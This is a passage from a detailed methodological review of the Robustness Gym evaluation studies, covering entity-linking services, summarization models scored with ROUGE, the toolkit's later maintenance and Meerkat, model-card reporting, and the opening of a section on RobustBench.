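The first paper contradicts itself about Amazon. It first calls Google and Amazon sensitive to capitalization, then gives figures for Google and Microsoft and lists Amazon among the stable systems. The scores show that the first mention of Amazon should have been Microsoft, and the follow-up paper corrects it. Amazon's score drops by 5.0 points, slightly less than that of Bootleg, which both papers also call stable.

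Goel and colleagues conclude that Google and Microsoft rely on capital letters to find names. That is plausible, but the two columns contain different sentences. Write *S*(*G*, *w*) for a system's average score on a group of sentences *G* written in style *w*, with C for the sentences whose names are capitalized and U for the others. Then the gap in the table is

*S*(C, capitals) − *S*(U, none) = [ *S*(C, capitals) − *S*(C, none) ] + [ *S*(C, none) − *S*(U, none) ].

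The first bracket is the effect of capital letters. The second is how much harder the U sentences are for other reasons, such as being shorter or giving less context. Removing the capitals from the C sentences and running the systems again would have measured the first bracket directly. If that had lowered Microsoft's score from 66 to 50, capital letters would account for 16 points of its 30-point gap, and differences between the sentences for the other 14.

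POP scores the same on both groups and WAT does better on the uncapitalized sentences, so those sentences aren't harder for every system. They could still be harder for systems that need a well-formed sentence.

It's also unclear what "not capitalized" means here. Bast, Hertel and Prange (2023), in *A Fair and In-Depth Evaluation of Existing End-to-End Entity Linking Systems*, found that 0% of the names in the same test set were written in lower case. Allowing for rounding, that is at most 28 of 5,616 names, too few to account for 909 sentences. The slice may consist largely of text in block capitals, such as headlines. Python's built-in check for title-style words accepts "Japan" and rejects both "japan" and "JAPAN", so a program that used it would count a headline in block capitals as uncapitalized. In that case the services would have trouble with block capitals, and testing them on lower-case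 text would not reveal the problem.

A paired edit avoids this confusion because the tester has to specify the change. In Robustness Gym it is a transformation, which takes a few lines of code and about 1,400 extra requests to each service. Capitals carry information, though, and a person may also hesitate over "turkey" in a short lower-case sentence, so some drop in performance would be reasonable. Running both an all-lower-case and an all-upper-case edit would show which one causes the trouble.

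Testers can apply the same idea to popularity, since head and tail mentions also differ in many other ways. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity* (2021) uses groups of entities that share a name, with questions about each. Systems that search for a relevant document were twice as likely to return a wrong one when the question was about the less popular entity. Because the entities share a name, the gap can't be due to rare entities having more difficult names.

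### Does the popularity baseline beat the services?

On AIDA, POP beat Microsoft by 1.7 points and the other two services by more. Goel and colleagues suggest that the commercial systems skip the hard part of the task and return the most popular answer. Their best evidence is a set of slices about American sports leagues. On 99 sentences about the NBA, for example, the three services scored between 7.1% and 9.3%, POP 13.9%, Bootleg 68.6% and WAT 77.2%. Sports reports use a city's name for its team, so a system that always picks the city will get nearly all of these sentences wrong.

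In the capitalization table, however, Microsoft is almost 10 points ahead of POP and 2.8 ahead of WAT on the 1,400 sentences with capitalized names. It loses overall only because of the other sentences. A system that always returned the most popular answer couldn't lead POP by that much, so the suggestion fits Google better than Microsoft.

A popularity rule also has an advantage on AIDA. Bast and colleagues found that the most popular candidate is the wrong answer for only 11% of the names in AIDA. They add that 44% of the articles are about sports and that even simple baselines are easy to tune to such a benchmark. AIDA's labels date from an older reference source, and one recent linker lost points for correct links. An up-to-date commercial service could lose points in the same way. POP doesn't appear in the Wikipedia report, where the "unpopular" slices would have lowered its score.

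In the follow-up, Goel and colleagues tried to correct the sports errors in a small version of Bootleg. They found training sentences in which a phrase such as "match against" came just before a name labeled as a country, and changed the label to that country's national team. They report a 25% absolute improvement in accuracy, but only on mentions where the model had wrongly chosen a country over a team, where accuracy started at zero and could only rise. Over the whole test, mistakes of this kind fell from 216 to 161, while the opposite mistake, choosing a team when the label was a country, rose from 201 to 254, so the combined total fell only from 417 to 415. Some of the new errors may be correct answers, since they estimate that 5.6% of the mentions right after such phrases are mislabeled in Wikipedia, and the trade would be acceptable in a sports application anyway.

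### What the toolkit contributed

The study used only subpopulations of two existing datasets, with no transformations or attacks. Subpopulations suited the study because they kept the number of requests to the paid services low. A tester could have produced the same numbers with Errudite or an ordinary data-analysis library.

The shared report was still useful because it showed large gaps between models, which are much easier to trust than anything in the Salesforce session. Readers can also check the results, since Goel and colleagues published the score and size of every slice. Without those figures, the flaws described above would not be visible.

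Little of this carries over to other studies, as a comparison with the Bootleg paper shows. Orr and colleagues report an F1 of 96.8 for Bootleg on AIDA and Goel and colleagues report 66.0, but the two teams evaluated the model differently. Orr and colleagues fine-tuned it on AIDA's training data, used a standard candidate list made for the benchmark, and pooled all mentions into a single F1. Goel and colleagues used a macro average and don't mention fine-tuning.

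### Later evaluations and the services today

Bast and colleagues made the most careful later comparison, running six linkers on five benchmarks, two of which they built from randomly chosen Wikipedia and news articles. They scored finding names and choosing entries separately, which recall on Wikipedia can't do. The best system, ReFinED, averaged an F1 of 73.3%, and a popularity baseline averaged 46.3%. REL, which was fourth in the Wikipedia report, came second with 67.7%, although it barely beat the baseline at choosing entries on the new Wikipedia benchmark. Bast and colleagues put this down to REL's reference data, which dated from 2014 and probably lacked many of the right answers. Goel and colleagues don't say which version of REL they ran, so the same may have happened in their test. The six linkers don't include Bootleg or any of the three commercial services.

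*Unified Examination of Entity Linking in Absence of Candidate Sets* (2024) tests published linkers as released, but without the hand-made candidate lists that many rely on. It also includes an AIDA portion based on 2020 news, with 924 entities that the older data doesn't cover. These conditions are closer to what a company would face if it downloaded a linker and ran it on current text.

The 2021 study's tests of commercial systems are becoming impossible to repeat. Microsoft will retire its entity linking service on September 1, 2028, and advises customers to move to its name recognizer or to the general AI models on its Foundry platform. Only the general models could do the same job, since a recognizer doesn't choose between two people with the same name. Google Cloud's documentation page *Analyzing Entities* still shows a sample result with a Wikipedia address, but users in a Google forum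 thread, *V2 API*, report that version 2 of the service no longer returns one. Goel and colleagues gave no dates or version numbers for the services they tested. A saved TestBench would preserve their sentences but not the systems that produced the scores.

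## Case 5: seven summarization models on news articles

Goel and colleagues' last case study covers seven published research systems that summarize news articles: Lead-3, NeuSum, BanditSum, JECS, T5, BART and PEGASUS. The team didn't have to run any of them, because *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) had already collected their summaries of the same articles. Those saved summaries stay the same, unlike a commercial entity linking service, which the provider can change or close.

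### The models and their scores

An extractive summarizer copies sentences from the article. An abstractive one writes its own text, so it can rephrase the article or merge several sentences into one. Lead-3, the simplest extractive system, always copies the first three sentences, which works well on news because reporters usually put the main facts first. NeuSum and BanditSum learn which sentences to pick, and JECS also deletes phrases from the sentences it picks. T5, BART and PEGASUS are large language models that write abstractive summaries.

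All the models except Lead-3, which follows a fixed rule, were trained on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with bullet-point highlights written by people. The highlights serve as the reference summaries that a model's output should resemble. Fabbri and colleagues asked the researchers behind 23 papers for their models' summaries of the test articles and matched each summary to its article. They could not do this for 38 articles, about 0.3% of the data, whose reference summaries were duplicates.

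The score in the Robustness Report is ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a model's summary *C* shares with the reference *S*. A word that appears twice in both counts as two matches. With |*C*| and |*S*| for the two lengths in words,

recall = matches / |*S*|, precision = matches / |*C*|, F1 = 2 × matches / (|*C*| + |*S*|).

ROUGE-1 recall tends to reward long summaries, and ROUGE-1 precision tends to reward short ones. The report's caption doesn't specify which version of ROUGE-1 the scores use. It is probably F1, which Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam identify in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) as the most commonly reported version, but a team comparing its own model would have to guess.

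Fabbri and colleagues scored every model on the whole test set. They also had three people who had written about summarization rate summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 5:

| Model | Type | ROUGE-1 | Words per summary | Summary words found in the article | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | Extractive | 39.9 | 87 | 98.3% | 4.16 | 4.14 |
| NeuSum | Extractive | 41.3 | 84 | 98.2% | 3.22 | 3.82 |
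| BanditSum | Extractive | 41.4 | 79 | 98.4% | 3.28 | 3.81 |
| JECS | Extractive, with deletions | 41.4 | 80 | 98.7% | Not rated | Not rated |
| T5 | Abstractive | 44.8 | 60 | 97.8% | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| BART | Abstractive | 44.2 | 62 | 97.7% | 4.18 | 4.25 |
| PEGASUS | Abstractive | 44.1 | 64 | 94.4% | 4.09 | 4.27 |
| Reference summaries | Written by people | | | | 3.26 | 3.77 |

(The PEGASUS row is for the version that Fabbri and colleagues call "dynamic mix". Goel and colleagues don't say which version they used.)

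The experts rated the references below Lead-3 on both of these scales and on consistency and fluency. Many references are bullet points strung together, and some contain links or teasers for other stories, so a summary that closely matches its reference isn't necessarily good.

### Five ways to slice the articles

The study used only subpopulations, and it defined most of them by comparing the article *A* with its reference summary *S*. The models' own summaries play no part in the slicing, so every model faces the same slices. The first two formulas use ROUGE between the reference and the article:

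abstractiveness(*A*, *S*) = 1 − rouge-precision(*A*, *S*)

distillation(*A*, *S*) = 1 − rouge-recall(*A*, *S*)

Here precision is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the article, and recall is the share of the article's words that also occur in the reference. A highly abstractive reference has low precision because it uses many words that the article doesn't, and a highly distilled one has low recall because it leaves most of the article out.

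The other three formulas depend on where in the article the reference's content comes from. The toolkit builds a matrix *M*, in which *M*ᵢⱼ is the similarity, for example the ROUGE-1 score, between sentence *i* of the article and sentence *j* of the reference. It then matches each of the reference's *N* sentences to the most similar article sentence:

match(*j*) = the *i* for which *M*ᵢⱼ is largest

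position(*A*, *S*) = Σⱼ match(*j*) / *N*

dispersion(*A*, *S*) = Σⱼ (match(*j*) − *μ*)² / *N*, where *μ* is the position

order(*A*, *S*) = the Spearman correlation between match(1), …, match(*N*) and 1, …, *N*

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Take an article of four sentences, each seven words long:

1. The town council met on Monday evening.
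2. It voted to close the old bridge.
3. Engineers had found cracks in two pillars.
4. A ferry will carry residents until spring.

The reference summary is "A ferry will replace the bridge. Inspectors found dangerous cracks." Seven of its ten words occur in the article, all but "replace", "inspectors" and "dangerous", so abstractiveness is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. The article has 28 words, so distillation is 1 − 7/28 = 0.75.

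With ROUGE-1 F1 as the similarity, the matrix is:

| Article sentence | "A ferry will replace the bridge." | "Inspectors found dangerous cracks." |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0 |

The first reference sentence matches article sentence 4 and the second matches sentence 3. Position is (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5, and dispersion is (0.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.25. The matched article sentences appear in reverse order in the reference, so order is −1.

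Order is a crude measure for summaries this short. If the reference has two sentences, order can only be 1 or −1, or undefined if both match the same article sentence. If it has three sentences that each match a different article sentence, order has four possible values.

Position has a different flaw, because the formula doesn't divide the sentence number by the article's length. A reference that draws on content around sentence 12 has a high position, whether that sentence is at the end of a short article or in the first third of a long one. The slice of "latest positions" will therefore contain mostly long articles.

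### What the report found

Goel and colleagues report four main results:

- Every model did worst on the most distilled examples.
- Every model also did badly on the most abstractive ones. T5 and Lead-3 both scored 9 points below their own averages there.
- The extractive models scored at least 9 points lower when the reference drew on late parts of the article than when it drew on early parts. For PEGASUS the gap was 5.9 points.
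- All seven models got better and worse on the same slices, although they work very differently.

Drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The test set has more than 10,000 articles, so even for a slice with a tenth of them, the standard error of the average score would be at most 1.6 points.

The result on positions is the best supported. Each gap compares different articles, and articles with late content may be harder for every model, if only because they are longer. But PEGASUS and the extractive models summarized the same articles, so subtracting one gap from another cancels any extra difficulty that lowers every model's score by about the same number of points. After this subtraction, PEGASUS still has an advantage of at least 3 points. Lead-3 is weak on late content by design, since it never reads past the third sentence. NeuSum and BanditSum can choose any sentence, so their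 gaps suggest that they learned to favor early ones. Fabbri and colleagues cite earlier research with a similar finding, that biases in the training data kept models from learning to select content properly.

### Why copying has a ceiling

The drop on abstractive examples is less informative, because the formula that defines the slice also limits the score. For any word *x*, let *a*ₓ, *s*ₓ and *c*ₓ be the number of times it appears in the article, the reference and the model's summary. Using ROUGE-1, the definition of abstractiveness becomes

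1 − abstractiveness = Σₓ min(*a*ₓ, *s*ₓ) / |*S*|.

A model that only copies, and copies no passage twice, can't use a word more often than the article does, so *c*ₓ ≤ *a*ₓ for every word. It follows that

recall = Σₓ min(*c*ₓ, *s*ₓ) / |*S*| ≤ Σₓ min(*a*ₓ, *s*ₓ) / |*S*| = 1 − abstractiveness.

However well it chooses, the model can't match a reference word that isn't in the article. In the bridge example the ceiling on recall is 70%:

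| Extract | Words | Matches | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1 to 3 (Lead-3) | 21 | 4 | 40% | 26% |
| Sentences 3 and 4 | 14 | 5 | 50% | 42% |
| Sentences 2 to 4 | 21 | 7 | 70% | 45% |

Sentences 2 to 4 reach the ceiling and have the highest F1 of any extract. Their F1 is still only 45% because an extractive model has to copy whole sentences, including the unwanted words.

Suppose that a model always recovers the same share of the reference words that appear in the article, and that summaries and references keep the same lengths. Recall and F1 are then both proportional to 1 − abstractiveness. As an invented example, if 85% of reference words appeared in the article across the whole dataset but only 70% in the most abstractive slice, Lead-3's score would fall from 39.9 to 32.9. That would account for 7 of the 9 points, with no change in how well Lead-3 chooses its sentences.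 With 80% in the slice, the score would fall by only 2.3 points. How much of the actual drop comes from this effect depends on the slice's average abstractiveness, which a Robustness Report doesn't list.

It also depends on which version of ROUGE defined the slice. Goel and colleagues mention versions based on single words, pairs of words and longer sequences. A slice based on pairs would put the ceiling on ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs, and would be less closely tied to ROUGE-1.

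T5 can write words that aren't in the article, so in principle it can exceed the ceiling, but in practice it adds very few. Fabbri and colleagues found that 97.8% of its words come from the article, against 98.3% for Lead-3. (Lead-3 copies everything, so the measurement must be about two points too low, perhaps because of how it splits up words and punctuation.) Even at face value, the T5 figure allows only one or two new words in a 60-word summary. The two models differ in the length of the passages they copy. The average word in a Lead-3 summary belongs to a copied passage of 58 words, and the average word in a T5 summary to one of 13.

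T5 can summarize in its own words, but on this dataset it mostly joins short quotations from the article, so it isn't very surprising that it had "no relative advantage" on abstractive examples. That pattern is an average over all the test articles, though, and T5 may use more of its own words when an article requires it.

The phrase also refers only to the size of the drop. T5 started about 5 points ahead of Lead-3 and both lost about the same number of points, so T5 was still about 5 points ahead on the most abstractive examples.

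A tester can easily separate the arithmetic from the model's performance by dividing each recall score by its article's ceiling, or by adding a row to the report for the best possible extract from each article. If that row also falls by 7 points on the most abstractive slice, the models account for very little of the drop.

### Distillation is partly a matter of length

The same ceiling affects the most distilled examples. Writing |*A*| for the number of words in the article, the two definitions combine to give

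1 − distillation = (|*S*| / |*A*|) × (1 − abstractiveness).

In the bridge example this is 10/28 × 0.7 = 0.25. A reference can therefore be highly distilled because the article is long, because the reference is short, or because the reference uses words that are not in the article.

Long articles are harder to summarize because there is more to leave out. But the other two reasons lower the score even for a model that selects content perfectly. A model that copies can't match reference words that aren't in the article, and a model that writes at a fixed length scores lower when the reference is short. Lead-3's summaries average 87 words. A summary of that length containing every word of a 60-word reference would have an F1 of 82%, but with a 30-word reference its F1 would be 51%.

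Goel and colleagues conclude that models struggle when they must discard a large amount of information. That may well be true, but their slices would probably show a drop even if it weren't. They also grouped articles by length alone, which avoids the ceiling because it doesn't use the reference. Grouping references of similar length, then sorting each group by distillation, would be better still.

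### Can ROUGE tell the models apart?

Goel and colleagues were surprised that such different models failed on the same slices, and they thought it likely that current metrics miss some meaningful differences.

Shared ceilings explain part of the similarity, and would even if ROUGE measured copied content perfectly. But there is also good evidence for doubting ROUGE. Fabbri and colleagues compared the ranking of models by ROUGE-1 with the experts' rankings, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.41 for relevance and 0.25 for coherence. A tau of 0.41 means that ROUGE-1 and the experts agreed on the order of about 71% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. They used 11 references for each article, while CNN/DailyMail supplies only one.

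Of the seven models, the three abstractive ones rank highest on both ROUGE-1 and the experts' relevance ratings. ROUGE-1 ranks Lead-3 last, but the experts rated it well above NeuSum and BanditSum. They also saw little difference between T5 and Lead-3, giving Lead-3 slightly higher marks for coherence, consistency and fluency, and T5 slightly higher marks for relevance. Averaged over 100 articles, the three experts' ratings don't show a large advantage for T5 that ROUGE doesn't measure.

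ROUGE gives no credit for a paraphrase. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, a 2025 guide, makes this point and recommends using several references. In the bridge example, a model that wrote "Boats take over from a cracked crossing" would share only the word "a" with the reference and get an F1 of 12%, while Lead-3 gets 26% for three sentences that never mention the ferry. A good model has most reason to paraphrase on abstractive examples, so ROUGE is least reliable on the slice where T5 should have had its best chance.

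More recent studies have mostly strengthened the case against ROUGE. *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the 100 SummEval articles that have 11 references each. The researchers picked one reference per article at random, ranked the models, and repeated this 100 times. The ROUGE rankings agreed only weakly to moderately, and some pairs were negatively correlated. When the researchers scored the human-written summaries against each other, ROUGE-1 varied by about 35 points within an article, compared with less than 20 points across the models' summaries. They warn that the two ranges aren't directly comparable.

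This experiment probably overstates the problem for the Robustness Gym study, which averaged over a test set at least 100 times larger. That averaging would largely even out random differences between references, but not consistent quirks such as the bullet-point style of the CNN/DailyMail highlights.

The slices also depend on how the journalist wrote the reference summary. If the journalist had reused an article's wording in its highlights, that article would have moved from "most abstractive" towards "least abstractive", even though the article and all seven models' summaries stayed the same.

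ROUGE is an even worse measure of summary quality for newer models. Casola and colleagues had three master's students rate summaries by four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and found little or no correlation with ROUGE on individual summaries. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) notes that people substantially prefer summaries from prompted models such as GPT-3, even though these models get much lower ROUGE scores than older models trained for the task. A tester who reran the 2021 report with a current model could easily find that it ranked last on ROUGE despite writing better summaries.

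Researchers have been slow to give up ROUGE. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam found that every paper introducing a new summarization model at the main language-processing conferences of 2021 used it, and 69% used no other metric. Casola and colleagues still found it in 79% of the recent summarization papers they surveyed. The usual replacement is to have a language model grade the summaries. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites a comparison in which these grades matched human ratings better than older metrics did, though the correlations were still low to moderate and varied widely between methods.

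### What made the comparison possible

The seven models are comparable because they all summarized the same test articles and one team scored all the summaries in the same way. Fabbri and colleagues had done the hard part by persuading so many researchers to share their models' outputs. Robustness Gym added the slices and the report. It also saves some computation by building the matrix *M* once and reusing it for position, dispersion and order.

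A comparison with another paper's ROUGE scores would be much weaker. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam point out that the most popular Python version of ROUGE uses a different list of stopwords (common words that a program can be set to ignore) from the original, and that papers rarely say which settings they used. SummEval's toolkit addresses this by offering 14 metrics through one interface with standard settings. It is similar to Robustness Gym, except that it standardizes the metrics and not the choice of examples.

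Because the summaries are saved, anyone with the SummEval files can also rescore all seven models with a better metric without running them. Some of the Robustness Gym researchers later built SummVis, a tool for reading summaries next to their source articles. A tester could also recompute abstractiveness for the 100 articles with each of their 11 references and count how often an article stays among the ten most abstractive. If most of them drop out when the reference changes, the "most abstractive" label depends more on who wrote the reference than on how hard the article is to summarize.

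## Case 6: Use and maintenance after publication, 2021 to 2026

Goel and colleagues wanted users to share TestBenches. In one of their examples, a user builds slices that test a model for gender bias and puts the TestBench on GitHub so that others can work on it. When the toolkit came out, Rajani told VentureBeat that the team hoped to make robustness testing "a standard component in the machine learning pipeline". Both goals depended on the software continuing to work, but development slowed sharply within a year.

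### Releases and repairs

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Goel and colleagues publish the full paper |
| April 2021 | Some of them publish SummVis, a tool for inspecting summaries |
| May 2021 | Meerkat, a data library that grew out of the project, gets its own GitHub repository |
| June 2021 | A shorter paper appears at the NAACL conference |
| 30 September 2021 | Version 0.1.3 of the toolkit, the last listed release |
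| March 2023 | The team relaunches Meerkat around large pretrained models |

The June paper accompanied a software demonstration. It leaves out the sentiment, entity linking and summarization studies, so its only test results are those in the BERT report. The developers ask users to cite this paper.

Safety CLI's page on the package, *Robustnessgym*, lists nine releases, from 0.0.2 to 0.1.3. The last came out less than four months after the conference. All nine version numbers start with zero, which under semantic versioning marks early development, when the interface may change at any time.

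Later work on the code is harder to trace. Ecosyste.ms' *robustness-gym issue stats*, a page in an index of open-source projects, counts 71 pull requests (proposed code changes), of which the developers accepted 65. The count dates from about late 2024 and includes none opened in the year before.

In the most recent pull request, from about 2022, Jesse Vig, one of the toolkit's authors, proposed capping Hugging Face's dataset library at version 2.0.0, presumably because newer versions broke something. A user had reported that the toolkit wouldn't import. The pull request was still open about two years later, according to Ecosyste.ms' list of issues and pull requests. The developers may also have changed code without pull requests after 2021. They probably did so earlier, since they opened one for each of the releases 0.1.0, 0.1.1 and 0.1.2 but none for 0.1.3.

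Robustness Gym's documentation still contains the phrase "under active development". Several links in the Quickstart are blank. The Quickstart code begins by importing a class named `Dataset`, but the examples for later releases use `DataPanel`, a class from Meerkat, instead. In about 2023, a user reported being unable to import `Dataset`, perhaps after following the documentation.

A TestBench helps a second tester only if they can open it. Someone who saved one in 2021 could still install the old toolkit and the libraries it needs, if they had recorded the library versions. Since each slice is a dataset, it would be safer to export the texts and labels to a plain file. The tester would then have to separately save the version number and the record of how each slice was made.

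### Who chooses the metric

The change that matters most for comparisons concerns scoring. The original TestBench took its metrics from the task, so everyone who tested a sentiment model got the same ones. In the developers' later examples, a class named DevBench applies metrics that the user writes. This is a shortened version of the example that Goel and colleagues give:

```python
bench = rg.DevBench()
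bench.add_slices([sst])
bench.add_aggregators({
    "my-sentiment-model": {
        "accuracy": lambda dp: (dp["label"].round() == dp["pred"].numpy()).mean()
    }
})
report = bench.create_report()
```

`sst` is a set of film-review sentences with the model's predictions saved in a column, and `dp` is the slice DevBench is scoring. The function rounds each label, compares it with the prediction and returns the share that match.

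This design lets users define their own tasks, so a hospital testing a program that reads scans doesn't have to wait for the developers to do it. Users can also add measures that earlier reports lacked, such as a confidence interval or the share of answers that change after an edit.

The cost is visible in the word `round`. The labels in this dataset run from 0 for very negative to 1 for very positive, so rounding turns a nearly neutral sentence with a label of 0.45 into a negative one. SST-2, the common two-label version of the data, leaves neutral sentences out. Suppose that a fifth of the sentences are neutral, and that a model gets 90% of the others right but only half of the neutral ones. A tester who rounds every label will report

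0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%,

while a tester whose function skips neutral sentences will report 90%. Both will call the number "accuracy", and the eight-point gap is nearly as large as the drop that BAE caused in the BERT report. With a TestBench, the task's definition would have settled the matter for both.

Even a comparison of two models on the same slices, the safest kind, now needs some care. DevBench attaches metric functions to each model's name separately, so a user can give two models different functions that share the label "accuracy". A paper can easily address this by printing the function beside the score, or the tester can share the saved predictions so that readers can rescore every model with the same function.

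DevBench also handled transformations badly. In 2021 Vig reported that it didn't add them to its slices, and the report was still open in late 2024. If the last release still had this fault, users who relied on DevBench would have missed the kind of test that produced BERT's largest drop. The documentation still lists the older TestBench module, so they could use that instead, at least where the rest of the toolkit still worked.

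### What Meerkat kept of slices

Much of the team's later work went into Meerkat, which Eyuboglu, Desai and Goel introduced in 2021 as a table that could hold images, video, medical records and model predictions side by side. They modeled it on Pandas, the standard Python library for tabular data, but designed it to handle datasets too large for a computer's memory. They considered evaluation a new bottleneck, because anyone could download a model in seconds but finding out where it failed took much longer. One of their examples selects all the photographs taken at night to see how a model performs on them. This selection is effectively a subpopulation, and they referred users to Robustness Gym for the scoring.

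The 2023 version has a different purpose. *Meerkat and the Path to Foundation Models as a Reliable Software Abstraction*, by Goel, Eyuboglu and colleagues, presents it as a way to work with foundation models, which are large pretrained models that can do many tasks. A user can filter an ordinary table of people by age because age is a column of numbers, but a table of pictures has no column for "contains a person". Meerkat instead uses a model such as CLIP, which turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that are similar when a picture and a phrase match. The user types "A photo of a person", and Meerkat sorts the pictures by how closely they match.

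To make a slice from that ranking, the user has to pick a cutoff. If *s*(*q*, *x*) is the similarity between the phrase *q* and the picture *x*, and *t* is the cutoff, the slice is

{ *x* : *s*(*q*, *x*) ≥ *t* }.

A second tester therefore needs the exact phrase, the cutoff and the version of the model that computes *s*. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that foundation models are sensitive to changes in wording, so "a picture of someone" might select different photographs. They want users to check and correct the results by hand, which should make the slice more accurate but also makes its definition depend on one person's judgment. Sharing the saved list of pictures would be the only reliable way to pass on such a slice.

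In this version, slices are mainly groups of errors for a person to look at. In one demonstration, a user looks for patterns in an image classifier's mistakes. The post doesn't mention Robustness Gym, TestBenches or Robustness Reports, and describes no equivalent of transformations or attacks. Meerkat still supports the idiom that is easiest to run, and extends it to images and other data that the 2021 toolkit handled poorly or not at all.

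The team had also changed its mind about interactive tools. In the June 2021 paper, Goel and colleagues criticized tools built around interactive visualization because they suit small numbers of examples and leave room for "subjectivity and selection bias". They argued that TestBenches made an analysis reproducible. Two years later, Goel and a partly different group called code a poor interface for inspecting and annotating data. Both positions are reasonable, since it makes sense to discover a weakness by looking at examples and then measure it on a fixed set. The 2023 version, however, concentrates on discovery.

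Meerkat stayed active longer than its parent. As of March 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 1,404 commits (saved changes to the code) by 24 people, the latest on 24 December 2024. By then the repository had moved from Robustness Gym's GitHub account to the Stanford group's. Its developers recommended it for exploring data, spot-checking language models, finding systematic errors and labeling validation examples.

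### SummVis and the other additions

*SummVis* (Vig, Kryscinski and colleagues, 2021) follows more directly from the summarization study, in which Goel and colleagues suspected that ROUGE was missing real differences between models. The tool helps readers look for those differences by marking where a summary overlaps with its source, both in exact words and in meaning. Readers can then check whether the article supports a claim or how much of the text the model copied. The tool includes precomputed outputs from several models.

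SummVis would help with the "most abstractive" slice, where a low ROUGE score could mean either a bad summary or a good paraphrase. A reader can tell which by looking at 50 examples, but the result is an opinion about those examples, and SummVis doesn't supply a score that another team could compare. SummVis is a sister project of Robustness Gym. Its code is in the Robustness Gym account on GitHub, and Vig, Goel and Rajani worked on both projects, but it doesn't necessarily run on the toolkit's code.

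Other additions instead brought outside software into the toolkit. Laurel Orr contributed a `CachedOperation` that runs Bootleg. Other contributors added support for models made with Ludwig, a tool for training models with little code, and Mandoline, a method for estimating metrics when the data changes. These additions made the toolkit more useful to individual users, but they also gave two testers more ways to end up with different slices.

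### Signs of outside use

Citations are weak evidence that people use a toolkit. AdvGLUE, for example, cites Robustness Gym to criticize it. A published Robustness Report would be better evidence. Two independent studies that scored models on the same TestBench would be better still, because their scores would be directly comparable.

The project's public records show that outsiders tried the toolkit, but not whether any of them published results with it. Of the 17 issues, 14 came from users with no formal role in the project. Several were about installation, one was a request for a graphical interface, and another was a question about whether something similar existed for tabular data. Very few outsiders submitted changes to the code. Collaborators wrote 67 of the 71 pull requests, and a program that updates software dependencies wrote two more. Only one of the 88 issue and pull request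 titles mentions TestBenches, and that one is for a developer's update.

The project's GitHub account listed only two public repositories in 2024, the toolkit and, presumably, SummVis. There was no separate collection of TestBenches for outside teams to add to.

These records would miss a lot of real use. People rarely file an issue when software works, and a company could run private TestBenches for years, as the Salesforce sentiment team may have done. A researcher could publish a TestBench without telling the developers. The records are better evidence of whether a community formed to build benchmarks together, as Goel and colleagues hoped, since a sizable community would probably have left more traces than two or three outside contributions.

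Teams also had little reason to be the first to publish a TestBench. A team using the toolkit on its own saves time from the first afternoon, as the Salesforce session showed. Publishing a TestBench takes extra work and helps comparison only once a second team uses it. Faster slicing does not solve this problem, but a conference or public ranking that required everyone to use the same TestBench might have.

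### Evaluation results in model cards

Newer counts of model cards show whether public reporting has improved since 2020, when 6% of Hugging Face models had any evaluation information, but they can't isolate any effect of the toolkit. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) used keywords to detect the sections in 32,111 cards and found that 15.4% had a filled-in evaluation section, compared with 74.3% that had a section on training.

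Most of the apparent rise from 6% to 15.4% comes from comparing a share of models with a share of cards. In 2020, the 197 cards with evaluation information were 9.2% of all cards and 21.4% of those that weren't blank. Whether reporting rose or fell therefore depends on how many of the later study's 32,111 cards were blank, and the high figure for training suggests that few were, which would mean reporting fell. The share of all models with evaluation results would have stayed at 6% if about 39% of models had a card. Goel and colleagues also counted any evaluation information, while the later study looked for an evaluation section.

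*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90 of 100 Hugging Face model cards, compared with about 15 in every 100 in the 2024 study. Practice may have improved, but the 2025 sample was small and deliberately spanned different kinds and sizes of model, so it probably included many well-documented ones. Its cards often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations, but rarely in depth. None of these counts distinguishes cards that report robustness results from cards that report only accuracy.

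The 2024 study gives a hint that automation can increase reporting. Only 639 of the 32,111 cards had a section on environmental impact, and software for building models appears to have written 542 of those automatically. The owners of the other 97 cards, 0.3% of the total, apparently wrote the section themselves. Goel and colleagues were probably right that people report more when reporting is easier, but this software added the section without a request from the owner. Someone who wanted a Robustness Report on a model card still had to install the toolkit, run the tests and add the results.

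## Case 7: RobustBench and shared evaluation harnesses

Robustness Gym never had a public ranking of every team's models based on the same tests. RobustBench provides one for image classifiers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) introduced it when its leaderboards held 127 entries. Language models have evaluation harnesses, programs that run many benchmarks on a model and score the answers. RobustBench and these harnesses show what has to match, besides the interface, before teams can compare their results.

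### One limit and one set of attacks

On the main RobustBench leaderboard, an attacker may change every pixel of a picture, but may not move any red, green or blue value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The limit is 4 for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. Croce and colleagues took these limits from earlier research, which kept them small enough that a picture should keep its correct label. Word substitutions have no comparable limit, which is one reason attacks on text can change the right answer.

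Write *δ* for the change to a picture. A model's robust accuracy is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ [ *f*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*) = *y*ᵢ for every *δ* within the limit ],

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Nobody can check every allowed change for a model of useful size, so testers run attacks and count a picture as safe if the attacks fail. The score can therefore be too high but not too low, and a weak attack flatters the model.

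RobustBench uses the same attacks for everybody. They come in a package called AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) presented in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Each of its four attacks runs only on the pictures that survived the earlier ones:

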